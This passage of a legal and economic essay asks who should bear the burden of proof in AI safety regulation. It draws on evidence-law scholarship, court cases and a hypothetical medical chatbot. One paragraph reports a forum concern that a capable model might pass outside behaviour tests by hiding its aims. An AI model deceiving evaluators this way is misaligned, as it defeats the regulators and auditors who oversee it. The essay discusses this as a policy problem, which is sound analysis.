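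This weakens the step from premise 2 to a duty. A large cost advantage is not enough if dangerous systems are rare, and how rare they are is a main point of disagreement. Two people who put the danger at one in five and one in a hundred could accept the same cost figures and still reach opposite conclusions. At one in a hundred, the regulator's proof would have to cost 99 times as much as the developer's before the burden moved to the developer.

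The probability can reflect what the decision-maker already knows about a particular system. Hay and Spier start with how common the harmful event is and adjust for any signal the court has received. In their example, the challenger's proof costs 50 per cent more than the defender's, and people obey the law 90 per cent of the time. The challenger keeps the burden of proof unless the signal is at least six times as likely to come from someone who broke the law as from someone who obeyed it.

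In the AI example, where the starting chance of danger is 5 per cent, a dangerous system need only be 1.9 times as likely as a safe one to produce a signal for that signal to move the burden to the developer. Suppose a cheap screening test flags eight in ten dangerous systems and two in ten safe ones. A flag raises the chance of danger to about 17 per cent, which is enough to move the burden. On these figures, requiring full proof only from developers whose systems are flagged would cost less than requiring it from everyone.

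### Why handing over the files leaves a gap

Critics of the cost argument can point to discovery, in which a court makes each party hand over relevant evidence before trial. If the developer must give the regulator its files, the regulator's costs should fall towards the developer's. Kraus himself conceded that modern discovery had weakened the case for placing the burden on the party with better access to the evidence. Posner reasons that where discovery makes the costs the same for both sides, the burden of production should fall on whoever has the burden of persuasion, usually the party bringing the claim.

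Hay and Spier reply that the cost of discovery is a cost of proof. Often only one party knows which files matter. If the defender tells the challenger that a cabinet contains nothing useful, the challenger has no reason to believe it, and may sensibly search the whole cabinet and find nothing. The defender could have avoided the search by producing the right page. In the companion article, *Allocating the Burden of Proof*, Hay raises the possibility that a party will bury the key document in a pile of others. The New York Times bore this kind of cost in its long search through OpenAI's training data.

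Even with the developer's files, an AI regulator would often lack the developer's knowledge of how to read them, so producing the evidence would probably still cost the regulator more. If disclosure cut the regulator's cost from $20 million to $8 million, the break-even probability of danger would rise from 9 to 20 per cent, and the duty to produce evidence would shift to the regulator for many systems. The break-even probability would reach 50 per cent only if the two costs became equal.

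Discovery also does nothing for a test that nobody has run, since somebody still has to pay for running it.

### Adding the cost of wrong decisions

In Hay and Spier's model the right party always wins. Hay's companion article, also from 1997, drops that simplification. He assumes that a party with the burden presents evidence only if its estimated chance of success, multiplied by its gain from winning, exceeds the cost of presenting. In the AI example, a regulator that sees a 5 per cent chance of proving danger would spend $20 million only if winning were worth more than $400 million to it. A developer that is 95 per cent confident would spend its $2 million on any system worth more than about $2.1 million to it.

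When the party with the burden is in the right but decides not to pay to present its evidence, it loses by default. Hay calculates the expected cost of such errors by multiplying the chance that this party is right, the chance that it does not present its evidence, and the damage from the wrong decision.

In the 5 per cent case, the burden fell on the regulator because its expected cost was $1.0 million against the developer's $1.9 million. Suppose the regulator has enough money to prove its case against only half of the dangerous systems. Its spending on proof falls to $0.5 million per system, but 2.5 per cent of all systems are now both dangerous and cleared for release. If each of those does $1 billion of damage, the expected cost of error is $25 million per system. The burden should then fall on the developer, as it should whenever a wrongly cleared system does more than $56 million of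 damage. Even if the regulator missed only one dangerous system in a hundred, damage of $2 billion per mistake would shift the burden to the developer.

Wrongly blocking a safe system deprives society of its benefits. Suppose one safe system in ten never reaches the public because its developer, perhaps a small firm, can't or won't pay for the proof. If the other figures stay the same, including $1 billion of damage from each wrongly cleared system, the burden returns to the regulator when each blocked system would have been worth more than about $250 million to society. That value might be defensible for a system that speeds up the search for new drugs, but it would be hard to defend for a slightly better chatbot.

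Hay also treats a larger stake in the outcome as a reason not to give a party the burden, since a party with more to lose suffers more from a mistake. A developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model has a great deal to lose. The people the system might harm may have more to lose, but they take no part in the proceedings, so the calculation has to count their losses as part of the social harm from wrongly clearing the system.

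He also sees a danger of abuse. In his example, a claim is worth 100 and each side would pay 25 to present its evidence. If the defender has the burden, it will pay up to 25 to get rid of a claim that both sides know is baseless. By the same reasoning, if anyone could sue and force a developer to spend $2 million proving its system safe, some people would sue in the hope of being paid to drop the case. The danger seems much smaller where only a regulator can demand the proof, because its staff cannot keep the money.

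Mistakes also affect how carefully companies build. Hay and Spier show that in their simple model, who bears the burden of proof doesn't affect how much care people take, provided the legal standard is efficient, because a careless defendant loses and a careful one wins either way. They don't claim that this holds in practice. Posner measures a penalty's deterrent effect as its size multiplied by the difference between the guilty party's chance of suffering it and the innocent party's. If the regulator has the burden and proves its case against half the dangerous systems, making a system safe saves its developer only half the penalty on average. If the developer has the burden and one safe system in ten fails to win approval, making a system safe saves nine-tenths of the penalty on average. The second figure assumes that no developer of a dangerous system produces convincing evidence that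 it is safe, which is optimistic.

How much evidence to demand also depends on how much harm an error could do. On Posner's account, if a wrongly cleared system would do $1 billion of damage, a further test that cuts the chance of clearing it by a tenth of a percentage point is worth up to $1 million. The developer may value the test less, because much of the damage would fall on other people. Posner notes that parties tend to gather too little evidence when an accurate decision benefits outsiders, and sometimes too much when they are fighting over money. The law can't make a party spend more on a case than the case is worth to that party, but he thinks the burden of production can push a party to gather somewhat more evidence than it otherwise would.

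### Where the assumptions fail for AI

Hay and Spier's rule gave the burden to the regulator at a 5 per cent probability of danger only because both parties already knew what the evidence showed. The regulator could spend its money on just the five dangerous systems in every hundred. A real regulator doesn't know which systems are dangerous, so to find them all it has to examine every system, at $20 million each. A developer that has not run the tests must also pay for them before it learns the result. The comparison is then $20 million per system for the regulator against $2 million for the developer, whatever the probability of danger. Hay finds the same in his version of the model, where uncertainty about the facts breaks the link between a party's chance of being right and the expected cost of its evidence. For tests that nobody has run, Bentham's simple maxim is therefore a better guide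 than Hay and Spier's rule, and the developer's cost advantage counts in full.

Hay points out that a challenger who knew the facts, and could not settle out of court, would bring only valid claims. The defender should then have the burden of proof, because it would lose every case anyway and nobody would spend anything on evidence. A rule that every developer must prove safety before release also covers the harmless systems that such a challenger would leave alone, so developers pay for proof on all of them. A duty that begins only when someone with good information objects would be cheaper, but few outsiders have good information before release.

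The assumption that evidence comes as a single block is weaker. Hay and Spier defend it by supposing that if one party presents only the favourable part, the other will supply the rest. But an outsider who has never seen the rest cannot supply it, so a developer could present a favourable selection. Suppose the regulator must pay an outside laboratory $5 million to check the developer's $2 million of evidence before anyone can trust it. The developer's proof then costs $7 million, and the break-even probability rises from 9 to 26 per cent. For a system with a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, the burden of proof would move from the developer back to the regulator. Economists call a product a "credence good" if the buyer has to take its quality on faith, and Posner uses the idea to explain why courts rely so heavily on cross-examination. Developers' test results resemble credence goods,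 so it matters who has checked them, especially when they look cheap.

Hay and Spier also assume that the evidence settles the question, but most evidence only shifts the odds. Posner gives the example of a witness to a shooting whose testimony is eight times as likely if the accused fired the gun as if he didn't. If the odds of guilt were one to two before the testimony, they become four to one. If they were one to ten, they become eight to ten, which is still less than "more likely than not", so the testimony doesn't change the verdict.

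Tests of AI systems vary a great deal in how well they distinguish safe systems from dangerous ones. Suppose 99 per cent of safe systems pass a test of simple questions, but so do 90 per cent of dangerous ones, because the testers didn't ask in the right way. Passing lowers the chance that a system is dangerous from 5 per cent to about 4.6 per cent. Even if the developer is the cheapest producer of this evidence, it is worth so little that it would probably fail Kraus's condition that evidence be cost-effective. Suppose instead that only 10 per cent of dangerous systems pass a more thorough test, done with fine-tuning and without safeguards. Passing that test lowers the chance to about 0.5 per cent, which could justify a much higher cost.

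## Supplying evidence and losing when the evidence is inconclusive

If one party can produce evidence at the lowest cost, that is a good reason to make it do so. Many people who write about AI also conclude that this party should lose if the evidence is inconclusive. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), by the American government agency NTIA, holds that those who release AI systems should be responsible for proving that the systems work as claimed. It quotes three advocacy groups, Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC, who want companies to "have to prove their AI offerings are not harmful". The groups object to leaving this proof to underfunded agencies or to the people a system has hurt. That is a reason for companies to run the tests and hand over the results, but not a reason for them to lose if the results are inconclusive.

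### Thayer's distinction and Stein's objection

In an 1890 article, the American legal scholar James Bradley Thayer separated the burden of production from the burden of persuasion, and thought the reasons for assigning them should differ too. A century later, Stein used this distinction to criticize Kraus, who wanted the party with the best access to evidence to bear the burden of persuasion in sales cases. Stein wrote that this party's advantage "evaporates" once it has produced its evidence at trial.

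The patient with the surgical clamp shows why. Before the trial, the hospital has the count sheets and she does not. A burden of production corrects this by making the hospital show the sheets to the judge or lose. Her lawyer can then interpret them just as well as the hospital's lawyer can. If the judge still thinks the two operations are equally likely to have left the clamp behind, one side has to lose, but the hospital's earlier control of the sheets is no longer a reason for the hospital to lose.

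In steps, the objection runs:

1. Better access gives a party an advantage only because others cannot see the evidence it has.
2. A burden of production brings that evidence into the open.
3. Once the evidence is in the open, both sides can use it equally well.
4. The burden of persuasion matters only when the evidence is in the open and the question is still undecided.
5. So better access to evidence is no reason to make a party lose an undecided question.

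Stein also doubted that a burden of persuasion would draw out hidden evidence. Suppose the hospital's sheets show twenty clamps before the operation and nineteen after. If it shows them, it will certainly lose. If it hides them, it will only probably lose, even with the burden of persuasion against it. A dishonest hospital will therefore hide them, while an honest one would have shown them anyway. The burden might even make honest parties less open. A hospital that believes it is innocent, but has a sheet with a smudged number, may hide the sheet for fear that any doubt will count against it. An AI developer with one strange result among forty could feel the same temptation. (Courts can also count a party's silence against it, but that is a separate rule.)

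Stein's objection doesn't show that the hospital, or the developer, should win undecided cases. Thayer and Stein both allow other reasons for deciding who should win them, such as a policy judgement that one kind of mistake is worse than the other.

### The schoolboy and the school district

In *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether one side's better information should decide who bears the burden of persuasion. Brian Schaffer had learning disabilities and speech-language impairments. American law requires school districts to write an individual education plan for each disabled child, and parents who think a plan is inadequate can challenge it at a hearing. Montgomery County, Maryland, offered Brian a place at either of two middle schools, but his parents wanted smaller classes and more intensive help. They enrolled him in a private school and asked the county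 to pay.

The law did not specify who bore the burden of persuasion. After three days, ten witnesses and more than fifty exhibits, the hearing judge found the evidence close, placed the burden on the parents and ruled for the county. A federal court then held that the burden belonged to the county. The hearing judge reconsidered, found the evidence evenly balanced and ruled for the parents, apparently only because the burden had shifted.

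The Supreme Court decided for the county by six votes to two. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's opinion began with the ordinary rule that whoever asks for a legal remedy must prove the case for it. She thought the parents' most plausible argument was that nobody should have to establish facts known mainly to an opponent. She agreed that school districts have a "natural advantage" in information and expertise, but said Congress had already addressed this by giving parents rights. Parents could see every record the school held about their child and, if they disagreed with the school's evaluation, get an independent one at public expense. Since 2004, districts also had to answer a complaint in writing, giving their reasons, the options they had rejected and the evaluations they had used. Parents who won could recover their lawyers' fees. In the Court's view, these protections left the school with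 no unique informational advantage.

O'Connor also doubted that shifting the burden would achieve much, because few cases end with the evidence evenly balanced. Districts already spent roughly $8,000 to $12,000 on each hearing, money that might do more good in classrooms. Her rule applied to both sides, so a district that challenged a plan would have to prove its case.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented. She argued that because the law required the district to provide a suitable education, the district should have to show that its plan was good enough. It knew all the local schools and how similar children had fared in them, while most parents lacked both that knowledge and the skill to mount a case. She also pointed out that the county offered Brian a suitable place only after the federal court had given it the burden. This is one episode, and the burden may not have been the cause,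 since Brian was moving to high school at the time. But if bearing the burden makes an institution more careful before any dispute begins, this is the sort of effect we should expect.

O'Connor and Ginsburg disagreed about whether both sides can use disclosed evidence equally well. O'Connor thought records plus an independent expert made the two sides close enough to equal. Ginsburg thought an ordinary family with a file and a report was still no match for a school district.

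The case concerns one education law, and the Court deliberately decided no more than it had to. It is still useful for AI as an example. If outsiders have strong enough rights to see the evidence and get expert help, a lawmaker can address the complaint about unequal information without making the better-informed side lose whenever the evidence is inconclusive.

### What the parents had and AI evaluators lack

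By that measure, people who check AI systems by agreement with the developer are in a much weaker position than Brian's parents.

| What the law gave the parents | What outside evaluators of AI have typically had |
|---|---|
| All the school's records on their child | Whatever the developer agrees to share, sometimes with assurances that nobody outside has verified |
| An independent evaluation at public expense | A few public or nonprofit testers, who need the developer's consent |
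| The school's reasons and the options it rejected | A system card, whose contents the developer selects |
| Advance sight of the evaluations the school will rely on | From under a week to about a month with the model |
| Power to summon and question witnesses | Staff who answer questions voluntarily |

The UK AI Security Institute is the closest equivalent to the parents' independent expert, but it has no legal right to see a model before release, and it did not get to test Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before that model came out. Regulators that can legally demand documents would be better placed, though they would still need experts to read them.

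Under some proposals, the state would license private organisations that compete to certify AI companies, and developers would choose which one checks them. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that letting developers pick their own auditors creates a conflict of interest. O'Connor's argument would have been much weaker if the county had chosen and paid the Schaffers' expert.

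The parents also had access to Brian, so their expert could test his reading or watch him in a classroom as easily as the county's psychologist could. An outside expert can examine an AI system this directly only if the developer provides the model. Records about the model are a poor substitute for examining it, just as school reports would be for meeting a child.

### When the developer's advantage survives disclosure

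Suppose a developer gives a regulator everything it has on whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, including forty tests, the transcripts and a description of how staff trained the model. In practice the developer would keep some of its information advantage, although Stein's reasoning implies that it should have none left.

The developer's staff may know things that the files do not contain, such as that the model did badly on one test because a software tool crashed, or that a safeguard worked only after several failed attempts. A regulator could narrow this gap by questioning them, or by making the developer explain each result in writing. Sometimes nobody understands the results, including the people who trained the model. Stein's objection then applies in full, because the developer has no informational advantage left, and its former advantage gives no reason to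 rule against it.

The regulator may also want a test that the developer hasn't run. A hospital can't recount its surgical clamps long after an operation, but people can keep testing a model for as long as somebody has a copy of it. A developer that can test the model overnight has a large advantage over a regulator that can only read old results. Giving the regulator the model, or making the developer run the tests it asks for, would remove most of that advantage.

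Omissions are harder to deal with. If a developer runs sixty tests and hands over the results of forty, the regulator can't ask for the other twenty because it doesn't know about them. A duty to log each test when it begins would help, as would penalties for false statements about what is in the files. But neither will work well unless someone outside the developer can find the omissions.

So the third step of the objection, that both sides can use disclosed evidence equally well, is often false for AI. That alone doesn't justify putting the burden of persuasion on the developer, because the first remedy for each remaining advantage is a fuller duty to produce evidence. The developer should explain its results, make the model available for new tests and account for every test it ran. Stein's conclusion holds where such duties work. But they may fail, for example when the developer omits evidence.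 The developer then still has better information when the regulator decides, which is some reason to make it lose if the evidence is inconclusive. That reason is stronger the more likely it is that the missing evidence would have changed the regulator's conclusion.

The burden of persuasion can also affect which tests developers run. Stein's point about hidden evidence doesn't cover this, because he was considering evidence that a party already had and understood. Suppose a developer's results are inconclusive, and one more test, costing $2 million, would settle the matter. The developer thinks its model has a 90 per cent chance of passing, and release is worth $100 million to it. If doubt favours the developer, it can already release the model, so it won't run a test that would only add a $2 million cost and a 10 per cent chance of losing the $100 million. If doubt counts against the developer,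 the test gives it a 90 per cent chance of gaining $100 million, so it will pay for the test.

A regulator that knew about the test could order it, which would impose a burden of production. The burden of persuasion adds something only when the developer knows better than the regulator which test would settle the question, as will often be true of a new kind of model. This difference in knowledge is probably the best information-based argument for placing the burden of persuasion on developers. But the argument assumes that a developer will run an honest test and accept the result. A developer eager to end the doubt might instead look for a test that is easy to pass.

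### How bad each mistake would be

The more usual reason for making developers lose doubtful cases is that wrongly releasing a dangerous system would be worse than wrongly blocking a safe one. Stein sets out a formula, which a paper of 1968 by John Kaplan supplied, for how sure a court should be before it rules for the party bringing a claim. With a regulator as that party, and danger as the claim, the regulator should block the system when

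P(dangerous) × cost of wrongly releasing > P(safe) × cost of wrongly blocking

Rearranged, it should block the system when

P(dangerous) > 1 ÷ (1 + cost of wrongly releasing ÷ cost of wrongly blocking)

If wrongly releasing an AI system is as bad as wrongly blocking one, the threshold for blocking it is a 50 per cent chance of danger, which matches the ordinary civil standard. If wrongly releasing it is 19 times as bad, the threshold falls to 5 per cent. Stein thought mistakes in either direction were equally bad in ordinary lawsuits over goods. He accepted that another rule might be better in exceptional circumstances, if lawmakers could define them in advance and they came up often enough. Permission to release powerful AI systems might meet those conditions.

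In *Burden of Proof*, the law and economics scholar Louis Kaplow (2012) derived a similar rule for decisions about future conduct, such as whether to license a driver, a doctor or a nuclear plant. A tribunal that tightens its rule stops more harmful activities and more harmless ones. Stopping a harmful activity prevents the harm but loses any benefit from it, while stopping a harmless one only loses the benefit. The tribunal should keep tightening until the gains from tightening further equal the losses. If both kinds of activity bring the same average benefit, it should block an activity when the probability of harm is greater than the benefit divided by the harm.

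Suppose an AI system would bring $500 million of benefits.

| Harm if the system is dangerous | Block it if the chance of danger exceeds |
|---|---|
| $600 million | 83% |
| $1 billion | 50% |
| $10 billion | 5% |
| $100 billion | 0.5% |

Kaplow's own example is a driving test, where an examiner should need to be much surer before passing someone who will drive a tanker of hazardous chemicals than someone who will drive the family car. He finds the same reasoning in medicine, where no sensible doctor recommends every operation that is 51 per cent likely to be needed.

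Kaplow's analysis suggests that who bears the burden matters less than how strong the evidence of danger must be. In his model, it makes no difference whether a tie ends in permission or refusal. Suppose that after reading the forty tests, the regulator's experts put the chance that the AI model is dangerous at 10 per cent. If the developer has the burden of persuasion under the ordinary civil standard, it wins, because the AI model is much more likely to be safe than not. The regulator can block it only under a stricter standard. So people who want developers to bear the burden because a disaster would be terrible are mostly asking for a stricter standard of proof, and shifting the burden without raising the standard would give them little of what they want.

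The experts' 10 per cent should already account for how rare dangerous systems are, so their rarity is not a further reason to resolve any remaining doubt in the developer's favour. The legal scholar Vaughn Ball warned in 1961, as Stein recounts, that using how common something is to weigh the evidence and then again to break the tie counts the same fact twice.

The harm and the benefit are hard to quantify. *Shifting the burden of proof*, a copy of Akash Wasil's 2023 post under a slightly different title, compares the permanent destruction or disempowerment of humanity with the benefit of having safe AI a few years or decades sooner. With figures like those, almost any chance of danger would be too high. But most systems don't pose that sort of risk, and people disagree enormously about the probability for those that might. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted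 in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, say that estimates of the risk from very advanced AI are not meaningful because no past data exist to calibrate them. If they are right, nobody can apply Kaplow's rule directly to the worst risks. A regulator still has to allow or refuse the release, and either decision involves a judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

Delay also harms people. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* compares proposals for "proven safe" rules with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. It argues that a safety test has to count the lives that faster diagnosis would have saved and the drugs researchers would have found sooner. Commenters on Wasil's post similarly complained that the FDA had often kept effective medicines from patients. One suggested copying aviation regulators instead. Another replied that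 aviation was the easier case, since too much caution there mostly costs money, whereas withholding a good medicine leads to deaths and withholding a useful AI system might too. On that view, wrongly blocking an AI system could do too much harm to ignore, so the threshold for blocking one should be higher than aviation would suggest.

A demanding standard has drawbacks beyond the loss of the systems that regulators refuse. Kaplow notes that the prospect of refusal discourages companies from investing in harmful and harmless projects alike. He also worries about governments that use the law against political opponents, and thinks a high threshold for prosecution can protect people from that. The same worry applies to AI, because a government that could block any model until the developer convinced it that the model was safe could use that power against a company whose owners it disliked.

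### Who is asking for a change

Courts often justify the ordinary rule by saying that whoever wants to change the status quo should bear the risk of failing to prove the case. Stein gives economic reasons for this. Enforcing a transfer from the defendant costs money. Letting claimants win when the evidence is evenly balanced would encourage weak claims. And people generally suffer more from losing what they have than from not gaining something of equal value.

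For AI, who bears the burden depends on which state of affairs counts as the present one. On this reasoning, a developer that wants to release a new model is asking for a change and should have to make its case, as should a regulator that wants to withdraw a model already in use. This matches *Schaffer*, where the burden fell on whichever side was seeking relief. Stein's point about losses supports the same rule, because withdrawing a tool that hospitals already rely on hurts more than making them wait for it.

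Opponents of regulation start from the present situation, in which companies may release software without asking anyone, and hold that whoever wants a new rule has to justify it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* quotes two politicians whose statements put the burden on people who want new rules. Zoe Lofgren, a member of the US Congress, wrote that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, called for rules based on empirical evidence when he vetoed an AI safety bill known as SB 1047.

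The status quo can't settle who should lose when the evidence is inconclusive, because lawmakers choose it when they decide whether releasing a model requires a licence. People who think developers should need permission have to defend that on other grounds, such as the harm a bad release could do or the fact that some releases are irreversible. A company can switch off a chatbot it runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so a regulator that waits for proof of danger may be unable to undo the release.

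Ginsburg's argument from duty also depends on whether lawmakers give developers a duty. If the law makes a developer responsible for keeping risk below a set level, as Wasil and colleagues propose, it seems natural to ask the developer to show that it has done so. Justice John Paul Stevens, by contrast, voted with the majority in *Schaffer*, reasoning that courts should presume public school officials are doing their difficult jobs properly. That presumption is harder to extend to a company that profits from the release it is asking permission for.

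### "Burden of evidence" or a ban

People noticed the two meanings of "burden of proof" as soon as Akash Wasil's post appeared in April 2023. One commenter agreed with him but preferred the name "burden of evidence", because they took the title to mean that companies must prove safety conclusively. The commenter expected that in practice a company would report how much effort it had put into attacking its own model and that it had found no problems. A company could provide such a report under a burden of production alone.

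Another commenter wrote that people who wanted to ban AI development should say so. Wasil replied that requiring developers to show safety beyond a reasonable doubt seemed quite different from a ban, though he acknowledged that his wording might have been imprecise. The critic answered that nobody knew what a proof of safety would look like, so a regulator that enforced the requirement as written would stop all development. The critic thought such a requirement would make sense only if people already understood that some types of model were safe and wanted developers to show that they were using one of those.

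The critic is right about literal proof, since no number of tests can bring the chance of danger to zero. But Kaplow's rule would demand zero only if the system had no benefits or its possible harm had no limit. At a threshold of 5 per cent, or even 0.5 per cent, the objection holds only if no one's tests can bring the chance of danger that low, which is an empirical question. Tests of a weak model often could, since a model is unlikely to help anyone make a virus if thorough testing shows that it can't follow a simple laboratory protocol. Tests of the most capable models may well fall short, and the rule might then work as a temporary ban on them.

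Wasil's original position was closer to the critic's reading than his reply suggested. In a footnote to the post, he conceded that nobody yet knew concretely what evidence would show safety beyond a reasonable doubt. As one criterion, he suggested a nearly complete understanding of how a model makes its decisions. Until companies could develop tests that proved safety, he wrote, "we should err on the side of caution." One reader, Greg Colbourn, fully agreed and thought a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people, would have to be flawlessly safe.

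The critic also predicted that, if regulators did not take the words literally, developers might have to submit a six-thousand-page "proof" that satisfied some agency, which only large companies with compliance departments could manage. Or they might have to prove something narrow, such as that a model would never produce a racial slur. The prediction raises an equally serious concern about the burden of production, because a developer can overwhelm a regulator with documents, or answer an easy question thoroughly, without supplying evidence about the serious risks.

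Another worry in the thread was that strict rules might hold back a responsible company and let a less responsible one build the most powerful systems first. Kaplow's driving test and the aviation comparison both leave out this harm from wrongly blocking a system, since failing one driver doesn't make another more dangerous. The size of the harm depends on whether the rules also bind the competitor.

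One exchange was about models that might deceive their testers. A commenter feared that regulators would settle on behaviour tests by outside auditors who couldn't see how the company had trained the model. A capable model might pass by hiding its aims, and companies would then have little reason to do the harder work of making sure it had no aims to hide. Someone suggested in reply that regulators should accept different kinds of evidence, including an argument that the training method avoids deception. A developer could then offer better evidence than a behaviour test, but to check it, the regulator would need training records that only the developer has.

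## Court rules for evidence that only one side holds

Judges were deciding cases in which one side held most of the evidence long before AI systems existed. They can order that side to hand over its files, and they can make it lose if the evidence doesn't settle the question. Between these two options, they have developed a range of rules that require progressively less of the opposing side.

Suppose a man describes his chest pain to a medical chatbot that runs on the developer's servers. The chatbot replies that he probably has indigestion, so he goes to bed. In the morning doctors find that he has had a heart attack, which permanently damaged his heart. He has a screenshot and his hospital records. The developer has its tests on heart symptoms, its logs of what the chatbot told other people, and the version of the model he used, which it has since replaced. In an ordinary negligence claim,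 he must prove that the developer was careless, that its carelessness caused the bad answer, and that the bad answer caused the damage.

### Making weak evidence count for more

The mildest rule comes from *Blatch v Archer* (1774), an English case about the arrest of a debtor who had escaped. Lord Mansfield held that a court should weigh evidence according to what each side had the power to produce. Thin evidence counts for more if the other side could easily have answered it and did not. The rule applies to both parties, so if a patient says he would have gone to hospital if properly advised, and his wife was in the room but doesn't testify, the judge may trust his account less.

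The claimant must still offer some evidence on every point, such as a cardiologist's opinion that any nurse would have sent him to hospital. If the developer tested the chatbot on heart symptoms and shows the court nothing, the judge may find the cardiologist's evidence sufficient. But the developer can avoid this by producing a few favourable tests, because the judge may not know which ones it left out.

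*Snell v. Farrell* (1990), a decision of Canada's Supreme Court, goes a little further. A surgeon noticed slight bleeding behind a patient's eye before a cataract operation and carried on. She later lost the sight in that eye. Either the bleeding or a natural cause could have destroyed the optic nerve, and no expert could say which. The trial judge found the surgeon negligent and required him to prove that he had not caused the blindness. The Supreme Court thought this unnecessary and left the burden of persuasion on the patient. But it held that when the defendant knows the facts best, a court may infer causation from very little evidence from the claimant if nothing contradicts it. It ruled for the patient, noting that the surgeon had watched the operation and could interpret what he saw, and that by continuing he had made it impossible for anyone to detect further bleeding.

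The decision concerned causation, so the man with the heart attack would first have to prove carelessness, for example that the developer never tested the chatbot on heart symptoms. The court could then infer from little evidence that the lack of testing caused the bad answer. It would probably be stricter about whether he would have gone to hospital if given a better answer, since he knows more about that than the developer does. Canadian judges may also decline to draw the inference. In *Benhaim v. St-Germain* (2016), doctors had failed to follow up a suspicious X-ray of a man who later died of lung cancer, and the Supreme Court upheld a trial judge who had refused to infer that the delay caused his death.

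### Evidence that has disappeared

An adverse inference is a conclusion that evidence was unfavourable to a party, based on that party's failure to produce it. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop. An apprentice removed the stones, and the goldsmith refused to give them back. Without the stones, the boy could not prove what they were worth. The judge told the jury to assume the stones were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them.

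Modern courts are more careful, partly because organisations routinely delete electronic files for ordinary reasons. Under Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, revised in 2015, the claimant must first show that the other party should have kept the information for a lawsuit, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and lost it beyond recovery. The judge can then order measures to repair the damage to the claimant's case. But the judge must find that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the information before telling the jury to presume it was unfavourable to that party.

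If the developer deleted the old model after receiving the letter from the man's lawyer, and did so to stop him from testing it, a jury could therefore assume that the model regularly gave bad advice about chest pain. If the developer had deleted it in a routine update before anyone complained, the jury probably could not assume this, because the duty to preserve evidence usually begins only when a party should expect a lawsuit.

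A court also cannot infer the results of a test that nobody ran. Economists have worked out when silence justifies assuming the worst, but a developer that never ran a test has no result to withhold. A developer that tested the chatbot and destroyed the results could therefore do worse under this rule than one that never tested it. The second developer might still lose because not testing was careless, but the man would have to prove that separately.

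### Inferring carelessness from the accident

An accident can itself be evidence of negligence. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a dealer's warehouse in Liverpool onto a man walking past. He couldn't say what had happened inside, and the trial judge rejected his claim for lack of evidence. The appeal judges reversed the decision, reasoning that barrels don't fall out of warehouses unless someone has been careless. Lawyers call this rule *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". Traditionally, the claimant must show that such accidents don't ordinarily happen without negligence, that whatever caused the harm was under the defendant's exclusive control, and that the claimant did not contribute to it.

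The control requirement is hard to meet when several people handled the object that caused the injury. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient in California woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not know which doctor or nurse was responsible. The court held that everyone who had charge of his body or the instruments could be called on to explain their conduct. This ruling would help the patient with the surgical clamp, who was also unconscious, though her two hospitals never worked together.

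Canada's Supreme Court abandoned the rule as a separate doctrine in 1998 and now treats such accidents as ordinary circumstantial evidence. In most American states, the rule allows a jury to infer negligence but does not require it to.

The first condition is the hardest for the man with the heart attack to meet. Even carefully built chatbots give wrong answers, so one wrong answer doesn't imply carelessness the way a falling barrel does. He would have a stronger claim if the chatbot had dismissed a textbook description of a heart attack, a case any careful developer would have tested. The developer has exclusive control of the servers, but it could argue that the man's wording helped produce the answer. If he had downloaded an open-weight model and altered it, he could not show that the developer had exclusive control.

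### Moving the burden to the better-informed side

A stronger rule changes who has to prove a fact. In *Campbell v. United States* (1961), the US Supreme Court said that, for reasons of fairness, a party does not ordinarily have to establish facts "peculiarly within the knowledge" of its opponent. If a court applied this rule to the chatbot, the man would have to show that only the developer knows how it tested the product. The developer would then have to prove that its testing was reasonable. The man would still have to prove his injury and what he did after reading the answer.

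Wisconsin Law Journal's *Admiralty* (2015) reports a federal appeal, *Kawasaki Kisen Kaisha v. Plano Molding*, in which the court refused to shift the burden to Plano because it took "peculiar" knowledge to mean exclusive knowledge. Plano, an American company, had ordered steel moulds from China. A train carrying them derailed, and the shipping line and railway blamed the way the container was packed. They argued that Plano had a closer relationship with the Chinese firms involved and could find out more easily. But Plano did not know how the container was loaded, and the court did not consider its past contracts with the firms that did know, or a vice-president's home in China, enough to shift the burden.

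The decision matters for AI because many firms sell products built on another company's model. If the man sued a clinic that had put its own name on the chatbot, the clinic could say, as Plano did, that it knew nothing about how the model was made. The developer could similarly argue that nobody, including its own staff, can explain why the model gave that answer. This defence should fail for the test records, which the developer has, but it is stronger for the model's internal workings. The Supreme Court's decision in *Schaffer v. Weast* suggests a further limit, since rights to see the records can remove the advantage the rule is meant to correct.

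Easier access to evidence doesn't usually shift the burden of production by itself. Wright, in *Burdens of Production as Unproductive*, borrows an example from the philosopher James Cargile. If you phone Smith to invite him bowling and demand proof that he is Smith, he can prove it more easily than you can disprove it, yet nobody thinks he must. If Smith phones his bank for a personal loan, the bank can reasonably demand that proof. American courts have no fixed test for allocating burdens, and Wright quotes the Supreme Court's formula of "policy and fairness based on experience in the different situations".

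California went further for product designs. *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) concerned a worker hurt while operating a loading machine. The state's Supreme Court held that once a claimant shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The court noted that the manufacturer held most of the relevant evidence, and it explicitly shifted the burden of persuasion as well as the burden of production. If a California court treated the chatbot as a product, the man would have to show that its design caused his injury, and the developer would lose if the evidence on risks and benefits was evenly balanced. American courts have not settled when a chatbot counts as a product.

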